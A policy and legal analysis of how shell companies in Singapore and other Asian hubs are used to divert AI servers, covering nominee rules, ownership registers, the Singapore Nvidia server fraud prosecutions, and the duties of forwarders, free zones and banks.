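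### Singapore's 2025 rules on nominees and service providers

Since June 2025, every firm providing corporate services in or from Singapore has had to register, according to ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*. Previously, firms that filed nothing with ACRA for their clients did not have to register or follow the money-laundering rules that came with registration. The act also forbids anyone to act as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper.

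A companion act requires nominee directors and shareholders to tell ACRA that they are nominees and whom they act for, according to Allen & Gledhill's *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024*. This could be the more useful reform for shell consignees, because police who find a nominee on the board can get another name to look for without first persuading the nominee to talk.

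Both reforms have limits. The provider must vet the nominee separately for each company, but only when arranging the appointment. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Corporate service providers to carry out fit and proper assessment* notes that the company itself must then ensure its directors remain fit and proper, which the people behind a shell have no reason to do. The nominee also supplies the name in the new register, and may not know who is really giving the instructions.

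A more basic problem is that the scheme relies on service providers, some of which have been the source of false filings. In 2021, ACRA learned that somebody had misused one person's identity to register that person as a director of more than 200 companies, mostly owned by foreigners. ACRA's investigators concluded that a provider's own staff had lodged the false documents, and a prosecution that began in May 2023 was still in the courts when FATF reported. In a separate case, ACRA (2025) announced the conviction of three people who had been authorised to file for service providers. They had faced 64 charges over false declarations and missing consents from directors.

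ACRA supervises these firms but did not inspect 45% of them during the five years that FATF reviewed. It considered those firms low or medium-low risk. FATF's team arrived only days after the new nominee registers opened and could not judge whether they worked. It warned that the registers might be of limited value because Singapore has found it difficult to hold local nominee directors liable for a company's crimes.

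### A new company orders US$40 million of servers

Suppose a company that was incorporated in February orders US$40 million of AI servers in June. It has filed no accounts. Its only director is a professional nominee, and its registered address is a service provider's office that hundreds of other companies share.

Any of these facts could be innocent. Developers often form a new company for each data centre, and a new company has no accounts yet. The size of the order makes the file look odd, but only the supplier, who cannot see who owns the company, knows about the order at this stage; the registrar does not. Customs learns of the goods only when they arrive, and has no routine reason to check how old the consignee is.

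| Registry | What a supplier can see | What local police can add | What a US investigator can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Age, address, directors, shareholders, capital | The declared beneficial owner and the person behind the nominee | The supplier's view, and more if Singapore's authorities share it |
| Malaysia | Much the same; ownership details only with the owner's written consent | The declared beneficial owner | The supplier's view, and more through a Malaysian agency |
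| Hong Kong | Much the same, with shareholders as of the last return | The company's own controllers register, if it exists | The supplier's view, and more through a Hong Kong agency |
| Taiwan | Basic file | Larger shareholders, as reported by the company | Unconfirmed |
| Thailand | Basic file | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| UAE mainland | Unconfirmed | The owner declared to the emirate's registrar | Unconfirmed |
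| UAE free zones | Unconfirmed | The owner declared to the zone's registrar | Unconfirmed |

In Singapore, the supplier would find the nominee and perhaps a holding company. The police would find a declared owner within minutes, though possibly nobody has checked the name. A US investigator starts with the same public file as the supplier, but Singapore's financial intelligence unit has access to all of ACRA's registers and can share information from them with its foreign counterparts.

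In Malaysia, the supplier could also make the sale conditional on the beneficial owner's written authorisation to obtain their ownership record. AMCHAM Malaysia's *Regulations issued to regulate access to beneficial ownership information of companies* (2025), a note by the law firm Skrine, sets out who may obtain ownership data. A server manufacturer is not on the list, but anyone with a beneficial owner's written authorisation can obtain that owner's record. A front man might well sign, so the authorisation would prove little, but if the buyer of US$40 million of servers refused to provide one, the supplier would have good reason to stop the sale.

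A bank handling the payment is better placed to check the ownership record, which it can get for RM20. If the record conflicts with what the bank knows about the customer, the bank must tell the registrar within 30 days. This is one of the few routine checks in the hubs that compare an ownership filing with independent information.

#### How much a shared address proves

A shared address is the easiest sign of a shell company to find, but also one of the most often misread. In 2024, BIS listed sixteen addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey as high risk for diversion. More than 1,400 entities had their address at one of them, an average of nearly 90 per address, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. The Wire China reports that US agencies had sanctioned or listed a dozen firms at one Hong Kong industrial building since 2023.

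Many tenants of such buildings have done nothing wrong. The Standard's *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors, outdated details* reports that two banks refused to open accounts for a beauty salon. The owner learned that the salon's address was on the US list, apparently because of the previous tenant, a company secretarial firm. She had to move before she could get one.

A nonexistent address is much stronger evidence. Cheng and Chen, in *Hong Kong firm sanctioned by US in Venezuela crackdown*, found that one sanctioned company had registered a fictitious address. A supplier can check an address cheaply by sending somebody to look, and should do so for a US$40 million order.

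### What striking off a company achieves

To disable a shell, a registrar can fine it, disqualify its directors, cancel its service provider's registration or strike it off the register. Striking off ends the company's legal existence, so it can no longer sign contracts or operate a bank account. This can be useful against a company that somebody is still using. Hong Kong's police identified more than 150 shells involved in fraud for the registry to remove, according to KPMG's *FATF Mutual Evaluation Report on Hong Kong* (2019).

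Most strike-offs simply clear inactive companies from the register. Hong Kong removed about 50,000 companies a year between 2013 and 2018 because they appeared to be inactive, while founders registered about 150,000 new ones annually. The process is also slow. Singapore normally strikes off a company after two years without annual returns, though FATF doubted that this always happened, and Malaysia usually waits three years. Both periods are much longer than the few weeks for which the company in the example would have had the servers.

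Malaysia's registrar can act sooner because it can strike off a company for any breach of the Companies Act, even if the company is still trading. The registrar must first send a notice to the registered address and give the company 30 days to object (SSM, 2025). If the owners have not yet moved the servers, the notice also warns them.

Any property that a struck-off company still owns generally passes to the state, but striking off recovers nothing from a shell that has already sent the servers on. Fines also recover little. Singapore's maximum fine for an ownership-filing offence, S$25,000, is less than 0.05% of a US$40 million order.

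The owners can also start a new company. SSM says that no Malaysian law stops directors from doing so after it strikes off their old one, although it can disqualify a director who habitually breaks the act. Singapore disqualifies anyone who has had three companies struck off within five years. These rules mainly affect the nominee, whose name is on the file. The person giving the instructions can hire another nominee, and Radio Free Asia's *One US-sanctioned Hong Kong company disappears, another takes its place* (2024) describes how quickly a replacement company can appear.

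Striking off a company too early can do harm, because prosecutors cannot easily charge a company that no longer exists, and a foreign court cannot easily order it to produce documents. Courts can usually restore it to the register, but that takes time. The risk seems greatest in Hong Kong, where the company itself may hold the only ownership register. A registrar who suspects diversion should therefore ask the police before removing the company, and should first secure its records and those of its service provider. Striking off a company need not end a case against the people who set it up. In the Singapore identity case, the prosecution over the service provider's false filings went on even though some of the 200 companies are gone.

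Acting against the service provider may achieve more than striking off its clients, because one provider can serve hundreds of companies. Between 2021 and 2024, ACRA cancelled the registrations of six providers for knowingly filing false ownership information. Courts convicted five individuals, fined them between S$2,400 and S$27,000 and barred them from acting as directors for five years. Losing registration is a heavier penalty than these small fines because it ends the provider's business.

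### Should ownership registers be public?

Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong all withhold beneficial ownership records from the public. Supporters of public registers argue that suppliers, journalists and foreign investigators could otherwise check a company without asking its government, and that more people reading the records would catch more errors. The case is stronger than usual for AI chips because a supplier that knows the real buyer can refuse the sale before the servers leave the factory. Researchers would benefit too. C4ADS, which puts Megaspeed's imports at US$4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

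The main objection to public ownership registers is privacy. Anyone, including criminals, can use them to find out who owns what, and most of the people listed have done nothing wrong. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with private life. Even restricted access can include many kinds of organizations. The law firm Skrine points out that Malaysia's list of reporting institutions has more than 30 categories, including racing clubs and pawnbrokers, and urges the registrar to be careful about whom it gives access to.

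Governments also disagree about whether requiring companies to report their owners is worth the cost. In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring this of domestic companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. US officials can still ask Singapore or Malaysia to open their registers, but the request is harder to make after that decision.

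FATF's findings suggest that publishing ACRA's ownership records would achieve less than supporters expect unless someone also checked the entries. An owner who uses a nominee to deceive an American supplier has the same reason to give ACRA a false name, and publishing that name would make the deception more convincing. Britain opened its ownership register to the public in 2016 but for years accepted filings without verifying anyone's identity, and public access did not remove the need for checks.

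For chip diversion, narrower access and better checking look like a better use of the money. Exporters of controlled goods could have the same access as Malaysian banks, with the same duty to report discrepancies. FATF recommended that Singapore verify its ownership data and that ACRA share intelligence proactively with the police, to catch networks of companies early. ACRA and Singapore Customs could start by comparing the names of companies less than a year old with import declarations for servers worth more than, say, US$10 million. Very few honest companies would be on both lists, and officials could visit every company that was.

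## Which crime a shell consignee commits in the hub

Sending AI servers from Singapore to China without a US licence is usually not a crime in Singapore, but lying to the manufacturer about who will use them can be. Singapore's prosecutors have built their case over Nvidia servers on this difference. They have to prove that somebody dishonestly told a supplier something false, but they do not have to prove that anyone broke an American rule, which chips were in the servers, or where the servers ended up.

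### Fraud by false representation

The offence falls under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. A person commits it by "fraudulently or dishonestly" making a false representation, according to the text in LawPlayer's *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position*. The section also covers withholding information they have a legal duty to disclose, and abusing a position in which they should protect another person's financial interests. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

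Suppose the Singapore company in the earlier example tells the manufacturer that it will install all fifty servers in its own data centre, when it has already agreed to sell them to a company in Malaysia. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the company made this statement to the manufacturer;
- the statement was false at the time;
- whoever made it acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

Emails and order forms would normally prove what the company said, and the agreement with the Malaysian buyer would prove that the statement was false. The company's state of mind is harder to prove. Broadly, Singapore law treats an act as dishonest if the person intends a wrongful gain or loss, and as fraudulent if the person intends to deceive someone to gain an advantage or cause harm. In a server case, the advantage is getting machines that the manufacturer would otherwise have refused to sell.

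Prosecutors do not need to show that the manufacturer believed the false statement or that the statement was material. Singapore created the offence for schemes in which a victim is hard to identify, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). The ministry's example is the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, where it was hard to prove that anyone had relied on the banks' false figures.

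The older offence of cheating is harder to prove. According to LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 415*, the offender must deceive somebody and thereby induce that person to hand over property or do something likely to cause harm. Inducing a delivery is enough without a financial loss, so a diverter could be guilty even after paying the full price, as diverters normally do. The manufacturer may not look much like a victim in that case, though the sale could expose it to a US investigation. Prosecutors would probably need a witness from the manufacturer to say that the lie helped persuade it to deliver.

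Section 424B took effect on 28 July 2023, nearly ten months after the first US chip controls. Prosecutors would have to charge a lie told to a server supplier in those months as cheating. The earliest statements in the Singapore server case allegedly date from November 2023, so section 424B covers all of them.

#### How much of this is American law?

The US control is evidence in such a case, but it is not part of the offence. It explains why the manufacturer asked about the end user and why a buyer might lie. Even if the United States later abolished the control, the buyer could still be prosecuted for an earlier lie.

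Singapore can prosecute a consignee for lying to a supplier without giving up its position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, because the same offence would apply to a lie told to a Chinese or German supplier about a restriction of its own. Such prosecutions would still indirectly enforce American rules to some extent, since suppliers would be unlikely to ask these questions without them.

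The approach also leaves large gaps. A company that tells its supplier it will resell the servers has not lied, and neither has one whose supplier never asked. The ministry says the offence also excludes genuine business mistakes and contractual disputes, so breaking a contract term against resale is not enough by itself. Prosecutors therefore depend on suppliers to ask a clear question and keep the answer. The US licence requirement for Singapore, in force since November 2026, should help because it gives sellers a reason to collect more signed statements about end users.

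### The Singapore server case

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and had gone to Malaysia, possibly on their way elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that K. Shanmugam, the minister responsible, said in March 2025 that the information had not come from any country. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the authorities thought the servers most likely contained items subject to US export controls.

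On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. According to Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), 22 individuals and companies were under investigation. Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were senior officers of Aperia International, a Singapore company that bought servers. The third, Li Ming, allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

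A week later, prosecutors added a second fraud charge against each of Wei and Woon, one for each supplier they had allegedly deceived, according to The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025). The suppliers were Dell and Super Micro. The prosecution told the court on 13 March that the whole case concerned more than US$390 million. Chambers attributes US$250 million of this to Wei and Woon's alleged fraud on the two suppliers. The remaining US$140 million presumably relates to Li.

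The next charges came more than a year later, on 2 April 2026, when prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identifies the recipient of the alleged statements as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. The case is easier to bring in Singapore because both the buyer and the office that received the statements were there.

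#### The charges of July 2026

In July 2026, prosecutors expanded the case to a third supplier, Asus, and charged companies for the first time. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that the end user of the servers would be Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech or Aperia Cloud Services (II). Police call these three related companies the Aperia Group.

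Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud charges each. Of the three companies, Aperia International faces five, Aperia Cloud Services (II) two and A-Speed one, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026).

Li allegedly told Super Micro, in two communications in November 2023, that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. He and the company each face two fraud charges. Luxuriate Your Life is closer than the Aperia companies to the usual picture of a shell, since police say the man who controlled it was only pretending to work there. But the fraud charge does not depend on the company being a shell, because a large company with real customers can also lie to a supplier.

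Police also issued an order barring the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. Wei allegedly used about S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy the house. The order prevents a sale while the case continues but does not transfer the house to the state.

Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that Wei pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said that he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. According to Alkhatib, they asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said that the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions.

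Changes in the rules seem a weak answer to the main allegation, because US licensing policy did not affect whether Aperia would be the end user. The changes might matter more to whether the defendants were dishonest, if they can show that they misunderstood what the suppliers wanted to know.

A better argument may be that "end user" is ambiguous. A cloud company that keeps servers and rents out their computing power could reasonably call itself the end user, even though its customers choose what to run on them. A company that resells the servers would find this much harder to argue.

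Hess describes the alleged scheme as one to reroute servers to China. The fraud charges, as the police describe them in their statements, do not allege where the servers finally went, and prosecutors can win without proving the destination. The pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies were due on 14 August 2026, and no verdict is publicly known.

#### The charges over 917 servers

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors extended the case to companies that had bought servers from Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced the new charges, which brought the total to five people and six companies.

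Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025, in 41 transactions averaging about 22 servers each. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global 35. Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global, faces 41 counts for allegedly consenting to the companies' offences. All three are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

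Shi and the two companies are charged with money laundering. They allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia International's fraud. Nobody has accused them of lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. Singapore also investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive but found insufficient evidence to establish an offence, EconoTimes reported.

### What the laundering charges add

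In Singapore, a person can commit money laundering by acquiring or converting the benefits of a crime, including a crime they committed themselves. The benefits can be goods as well as cash.

Under the July charges, Woon and Lim each allegedly received about S$1.2 million in personal bank accounts, including about S$1 million in benefits from crime. Wei allegedly received S$5.8 million, including S$3.2 million in such benefits, in addition to the S$38 million for the house. If none of these sums overlap, the three officers allegedly received about S$43 million in benefits from crime.

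Confiscation can remove the profit from diversion after the servers have gone. The house and bank accounts are worth about S$56 million, whereas a company registrar could fine the company a few thousand dollars or strike it off. But confiscation will depend on what prosecutors can prove, and it appears from police figures that nearly a third of the money for the house was not criminal.

The November charges treat the servers themselves as the benefit of the fraud. That could make these charges the more important precedent, because they cover sales inside the hub, which can take place without a customs declaration. Prosecutors can charge a buyer with laundering if it had reason to know how the seller obtained the goods, even if it made no promise to the American manufacturer.

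The main dispute in Shi's case will probably be what counts as a reason to know. A buyer who has seen Aperia's promise to keep the servers would have reasonable grounds to believe that something was wrong, but one who bought ordinary stock from an established dealer at a normal price might not. If courts set the standard low, honest resellers would have to investigate how every supplier got its goods, but if they set it high, a diverter could protect itself by putting a company that asks no questions between the one that lied and the final buyer.

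The laundering charges also depend on the fraud. If the court finds that Aperia's statements were true, or that its officers honestly believed them, the 917 servers were not the benefit of fraud, and the laundering case against the later buyers should fail.

### Fraudulent trading and the smaller charges

Li faces a charge of fraudulent trading, which means knowingly taking part in running a company's business for a fraudulent purpose. The charge suits shell companies particularly well because it covers the business rather than a single statement, and the offender does not have to be a director. It can therefore apply to a controller who is not named in the company register.

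The maximum sentence is seven years, and Singapore's courts impose long terms for this kind of offence. *Key Member Behind Goods And Services Tax Missing Trader Fraud Syndicate Sentenced* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) reports a six-year sentence in an unrelated tax case, under an older version of the offence in the Companies Act.

The table gives the maximum for each charge, as police have described it.

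| Offence | Who faces it in the server case | Maximum per charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | Wei, Woon, Lim, Li and four companies | 20 years, a fine or both; for a company, a fine |
| Laundering, by acquiring or converting money | Wei, Woon and Lim | 10 years, S$500,000 or both |
| Laundering, by acquiring servers | Superphi and NJ Global, with Shi as an officer who allegedly consented | 10 years, S$500,000 or both; for a company, S$1 million or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater |
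| Fraudulent trading | Li | 7 years, S$15,000 or both |
| Helping someone get unauthorised access to another company's bank account | Li | 2 years, S$5,000 or both |
| Encouraging or helping another company's director to neglect their duties | Li | 12 months or S$5,000, and possibly a ban from managing companies for up to five years |

None of the charges is a customs offence, although Singapore Customs opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible breaches of the customs and import-export laws. If the servers went to Malaysia, as the authorities say, the export papers may have been accurate, but the alleged lie to the suppliers would be a crime either way.

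### When the company is guilty and when its officers are

A company can act only through people, so prosecutors need a rule for whose statements count as the company's. In the server case, they rely on the positions of the people who allegedly made the statements. Wei, Woon and Lim were key officers of the Aperia companies, and Li allegedly controlled Luxuriate Your Life. The case against a company would be much weaker if a junior employee had lied without the managers' knowledge.

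Convicting the company may achieve little if it is a shell. Superphi and NJ Global face a theoretical maximum of at least S$41 million in fines across their 41 counts, but a court cannot collect fines from a company with no money. Charges against officers matter more because officers can be imprisoned and cannot avoid punishment by dissolving, as a company might.

The three Aperia officers are charged with conspiracy, so prosecutors must prove an agreement to deceive the suppliers, but not that each officer personally wrote to Dell or Super Micro. They can therefore charge a finance chief who arranged the orders but left the correspondence to the sales team, if she knew about the false statements and agreed to them.

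Shi, by contrast, is accused of consenting, as a key officer, to laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Consent implies that he knew what the companies were doing, so holding a title would not be enough by itself to convict him.

A professional nominee is harder to convict, because someone who lends their name to a shell, signs the annual return and never sees an order for servers has made no false statement to a supplier. A prosecutor might instead charge the nominee with failing to exercise reasonable diligence as a director. Li was charged with encouraging or helping a director to neglect this duty, which suggests that Singapore is willing to use the offence in chip cases. The maximum penalty of 12 months in prison or a S$5,000 fine is light given the sums involved, but a ban from managing companies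 could end a professional nominee's livelihood.

### Three cases that test the theory

#### The supplier knew the truth

Suppose the manufacturer's sales manager knows that the Singapore company will resell the servers, and helps it to fill in the end-user form anyway.

If everyone who approved the sale knew the truth, a charge of cheating fails because the form deceived nobody. The false form may still be fraud by false representation, which does not require a deceived victim. Intent would be difficult to prove, though, since a buyer can hardly intend to deceive a supplier that it knows is part of the plan. Prosecutors would have to show that the form was meant to deceive someone else, such as a bank or a US official.

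In a large company, though, the sales manager may know things that the compliance department does not. If the form was meant to get the order past compliance staff, the buyer did intend to deceive people at the supplier, and even a cheating charge might succeed. The sales manager could face charges of conspiracy, or of abusing a position in which he should have protected his employer's financial interests.

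The US case over Super Micro's servers shows why defence lawyers will ask who knew what. American prosecutors have charged a Super Micro co-founder, who denies the charges, and another defendant has pleaded guilty, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. That case does not establish that anyone at Super Micro knew the truth about the orders in Singapore. Singapore's prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, Sizov (2026) noted in July in *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*.

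#### The buyer decided to resell later

Now suppose that the company honestly plans to use the servers, loses its main customer six months later and sells them to a broker.

Fraud requires a false statement, and the company did not make one. When it said what it would do with the servers, it was stating its intention, and it did intend that at the time. The resale may break the contract with the manufacturer, or US law, without being fraud in Singapore. A laundering charge against the broker should also fail, because the company obtained the servers honestly.

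Prosecutors might try the part of section 424B that punishes a dishonest failure to disclose. They would need to show that the company had a legal duty to tell the manufacturer about its change of plan. A contract requiring the manufacturer's consent to any resale would strengthen this argument, but a court might not accept it. Otherwise, the best charge would be making a false export declaration, if the company lied to customs when the servers left.

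Every diverter has an incentive to say that it changed its mind, so dates are crucial. An order from the next buyer that predates the statement to the manufacturer would be very strong evidence against that claim, as would a deposit from that buyer that paid for the servers.

The dates in the Aperia case may help the prosecution. The alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global began in May 2024, and the alleged statements to suppliers continued until February 2025. A change of plan could explain one early resale, but it is a much less convincing explanation if a company kept reselling servers for nine months while telling suppliers it would be the end user of new ones. To use this argument, prosecutors would have to match the resold servers to particular orders and statements.

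#### Somebody made the statement abroad

The Penal Code normally applies to acts in Singapore. Mothership (2023) reports that the High Court confirmed in a 2023 case about theft on a cruise ship that domestic criminal law generally does not cover conduct abroad unless another provision extends it.

One such provision is section 4B, in Singapore Statutes Online's *Penal Code 1871* (2021). It treats certain offences as committed in Singapore if part of the conduct takes place there. It can also apply if the offender intended a gain or loss and that gain or loss occurs in Singapore. The provision covers only offences in a schedule to the code, so a prosecutor would first have to confirm that fraud by false representation is one of them. If it is, the result depends on the route the statement took:

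- **Singapore to Texas.** A manager who emails the manufacturer's head office from Singapore has done at least part of the act there. This should be the easiest case.
- **Shanghai to Singapore.** An email to the manufacturer's Singapore branch arguably completes the representation in Singapore, even though the sender is abroad.
- **Shanghai to Texas, with delivery in Singapore.** The entire conversation takes place abroad. Prosecutors would have to rely on the gain, such as the arrival of the servers or the profit in a Singapore bank.
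- **Shanghai to Texas, with delivery in Malaysia.** If the Singapore company only receives an invoice, there may be no conduct or gain in Singapore, and the offence probably fails.

Laundering charges may fill part of this gap. Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992* defines criminal conduct to include serious offences committed "in Singapore or elsewhere". If someone lied in Shanghai and then brought the servers or the profits to Singapore, prosecutors could charge the person who received them.

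However, a foreign offence generally counts only if the same conduct would be a serious crime in Singapore. Reexporting a chip without a US licence would probably not qualify by itself. Deceiving the manufacturer probably would, so the deception matters even when Singapore cannot prosecute it directly.

### What prosecutors in the other five hubs could charge

Malaysia, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates all punish fraud, forgery, false customs declarations and money laundering in some form. They probably differ from Singapore mainly in how much prosecutors must prove about the supplier.

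Malaysia's offence of cheating has the same colonial origin as Singapore's and similar wording, so a prosecutor would normally need to show that the lie deceived the supplier into delivering the servers. Hong Kong's fraud offence also requires the deceit to induce somebody to act. In both places, an American manufacturer might have to send a witness or provide records. Prosecutors should be able to get this evidence if the manufacturer is an honest victim. If its own staff may have been involved, it has less reason to cooperate and deception is harder to prove.

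A false declaration charge is simpler because the lie was told to the customs service, which already has the document. It is also the obvious charge for Malaysia's two airport seizures. It is much less useful against a company that deceives its supplier and then describes the servers correctly to customs.

Forgery requires a false document, not just a false statement. A real company's signed promise to keep its servers is a genuine document even if the promise is a lie. A fabricated end-user certificate, or a form signed in the name of a person who never saw it, would normally be forgery. Taiwan's criminal law also punishes false entries in business records, which may cover some papers that are not forgeries in the ordinary sense.

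Prosecutors can win an unlicensed-export case without proving that anyone lied, but only if the hub's own law required a licence. In Malaysia, they would have to prove the link to weapons that the catch-all provision requires, unless a court reads the chip permit more broadly. In all five hubs, prosecutors can also charge later buyers with laundering, but they would still have to identify a local offence, or a comparable foreign one, that produced the goods or money.

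| Jurisdiction | Likely charge for lying to the supplier | Other likely charges | AI chip cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud by false representation, with no need for a deceived victim | False declaration, laundering, fraudulent trading | Five people and six companies charged |
| Malaysia | Cheating, if the lie led the supplier to deliver | False declaration, forgery, export without a chip permit, laundering | Investigations and two large seizures, but no publicly known charges from the seizures |
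| Hong Kong | Fraud, if the deceit led somebody to act | False declaration, forgery, unlicensed export of listed goods, laundering | Unconfirmed |
| Taiwan | Fraud, if deception led to the delivery | Forgery or false business records, unlicensed export of controlled goods, laundering | Unconfirmed |
| Thailand | Fraud; exact elements unconfirmed | False declaration, forgery, laundering | Unconfirmed |
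| UAE | Fraud; exact elements unconfirmed | False declaration, forgery, laundering | Unconfirmed |

Singapore is the only one of the six hubs where charges in an AI chip case are well documented. In March 2025, Malaysia was examining whether the servers that arrived from Singapore involved a breach of Malaysian law, according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, but the outcome is unclear. The evidence on Hong Kong, Taiwan, Thailand and the UAE is too limited to show whether prosecutors there have brought such a case.

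A shell in Malaysia or Thailand may also have sent its false statement to another country. If it ordered its servers through a manufacturer's regional office in Singapore, that office received the statement, and Singapore might have a better fraud case than the country that received the goods.

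## Who besides the shell company can be held or pressed

A shell company has little to lose from a conviction, but the businesses it depends on have more. A freight forwarder moves the servers, a bank handles the payment, and a warehouse or data centre may house the machines. Governments and trading partners can reach these businesses in four ways:

- **Criminal liability.** Prosecutors must prove what a business did and, usually, what it knew or had reason to suspect.
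- **Licensing.** An agency can suspend or withdraw a licence that the business needs, often without proving a crime.
- **Supervision.** A regulator can inspect the business, demand records and order it to improve its checks.
- **Commercial pressure.** A supplier can refuse to sell, or a lender to lend, without proving anything or holding a hearing.

Commercial pressure can work within days because it needs no proof, which also makes it the measure most likely to hurt a company that has done nothing wrong.

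### Freight forwarders and customs brokers

A forwarder sees the consignee's name, the route and the declared contents, and is often the first to hear when somebody changes the destination. It rarely opens a crate and normally does not see what the buyer promised the manufacturer. A customs broker, which files declarations for other companies, may see only the documents.

In Singapore, a forwarder or shipping agent must obtain a customs permit before arranging a transhipment, according to Singapore Customs' *Transhipment Procedures Overview*. Singapore Customs' *Circular 09 2025* also tells traders and brokers to describe goods accurately and in full. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Customs Issues Circular on Full Declaration of Product Information* lists the supplier or manufacturer and the ultimate use of the goods among the details to include. Customs can then compare the declared end use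 with the one the buyer gave the manufacturer. If the declared end use is false, the lie was told to a Singapore agency, so prosecutors may not need a witness from Dell or Super Micro.

Singapore's weapons test for unlisted goods applies to any business "handling" them, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025*, so a forwarder can break the strategic-goods law without owning the servers. Because that test rarely covers a sale to a commercial buyer, the forwarder is more likely to be charged with making a false declaration or knowingly helping with a fraud. A forwarder that copied a false description from the shipper's invoice in good faith has a much better defence than one that invented it.

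Singapore Customs addressed its April 2025 circular on AI chips to brokers as well as traders. Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries export controls* highlights the circular's warning against deliberate circumvention by Singapore intermediaries. A broker who received the circular would find it harder to plead ignorance, as would a trader.

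Under Singapore's law on confiscating criminal benefits, anyone who learns something in the course of business that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that property is the proceeds of a serious crime must report it. This duty covers forwarders and landlords as well as banks. As with the laundering charges, a missing US licence would probably not be enough by itself to trigger the duty.

According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), US prosecutors accuse two businessmen of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to evade US controls. They also allege that export paperwork misstated the contents and destination. If the logistics employees knew that, they could have stopped the shipment. But the US charges are poor evidence of what Hong Kong's own authorities would do.

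### Free-zone operators and cargo handlers

Singapore began licensing the operators of its free trade zones in March 2024. Chee (2023) told parliament in *Second reading speech by Senior Minister of State for Finance* that the change came with new rules for cargo handlers and stronger enforcement powers for customs. The operator runs the zone, while a cargo handler stores, processes or moves goods inside it. The definitions in the *Free Trade Zones Act 1966* allow one company to do both.

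According to Singapore Customs' *Free Trade Zone Operator Licence*, an applicant needs a good compliance record with customs and must submit three years of audited accounts and a list of its business partners. The amending bill on Singapore Statutes Online lets customs impose conditions at any time, including a duty to assist its officers, and provides for suspending or revoking the licence. Customs would be unlikely to shut down an airport cargo zone's operator over one crate of servers, because that would stop much lawful trade. A new condition, such as tighter control over who may collect cargo, is a more believable threat.

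Cargo handlers and air cargo agents need no such licence but must obey customs orders, according to ASEAN Briefing's *Singapore to Amend Free Trade Zones Act*. Handlers must also report to customs on the goods they hold. Under the *Free Trade Zones Regulations 1969*, a handler with a suspicion of the kind described in the act has one business day to tell the zone's operator. That is quick by the standards of a company registry, but servers changing planes may be in the zone for only a day or two, and the operator still has to act on the information.

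There is little evidence on zone operators' duties in the other hubs. Free-zone authorities in the United Arab Emirates may have the most power over shell companies, because they typically license the companies in their zones and often rent them their premises. An authority could therefore take away both a shell's licence and its address. But it also earns fees from its tenants and competes with other zones for them, which gives it a reason not to scrutinise them closely.

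### Banks and trade financiers

A bank that processes a payment can see who paid, how much, and whether the sum fits the customer's normal business. A bank that finances the trade also sees invoices and shipping documents. A bank lending for a data centre can ask for far more, including the tenants' names and contracts, though none of these banks normally sees the servers.

All six hubs require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. A bank commits an offence if it fails to report a suspicion the law covers, or knowingly helps to launder criminal money. Financing a purchase that breaks only a US export rule is generally not an offence in the hub, although an international bank also has to consider its exposure in the United States.

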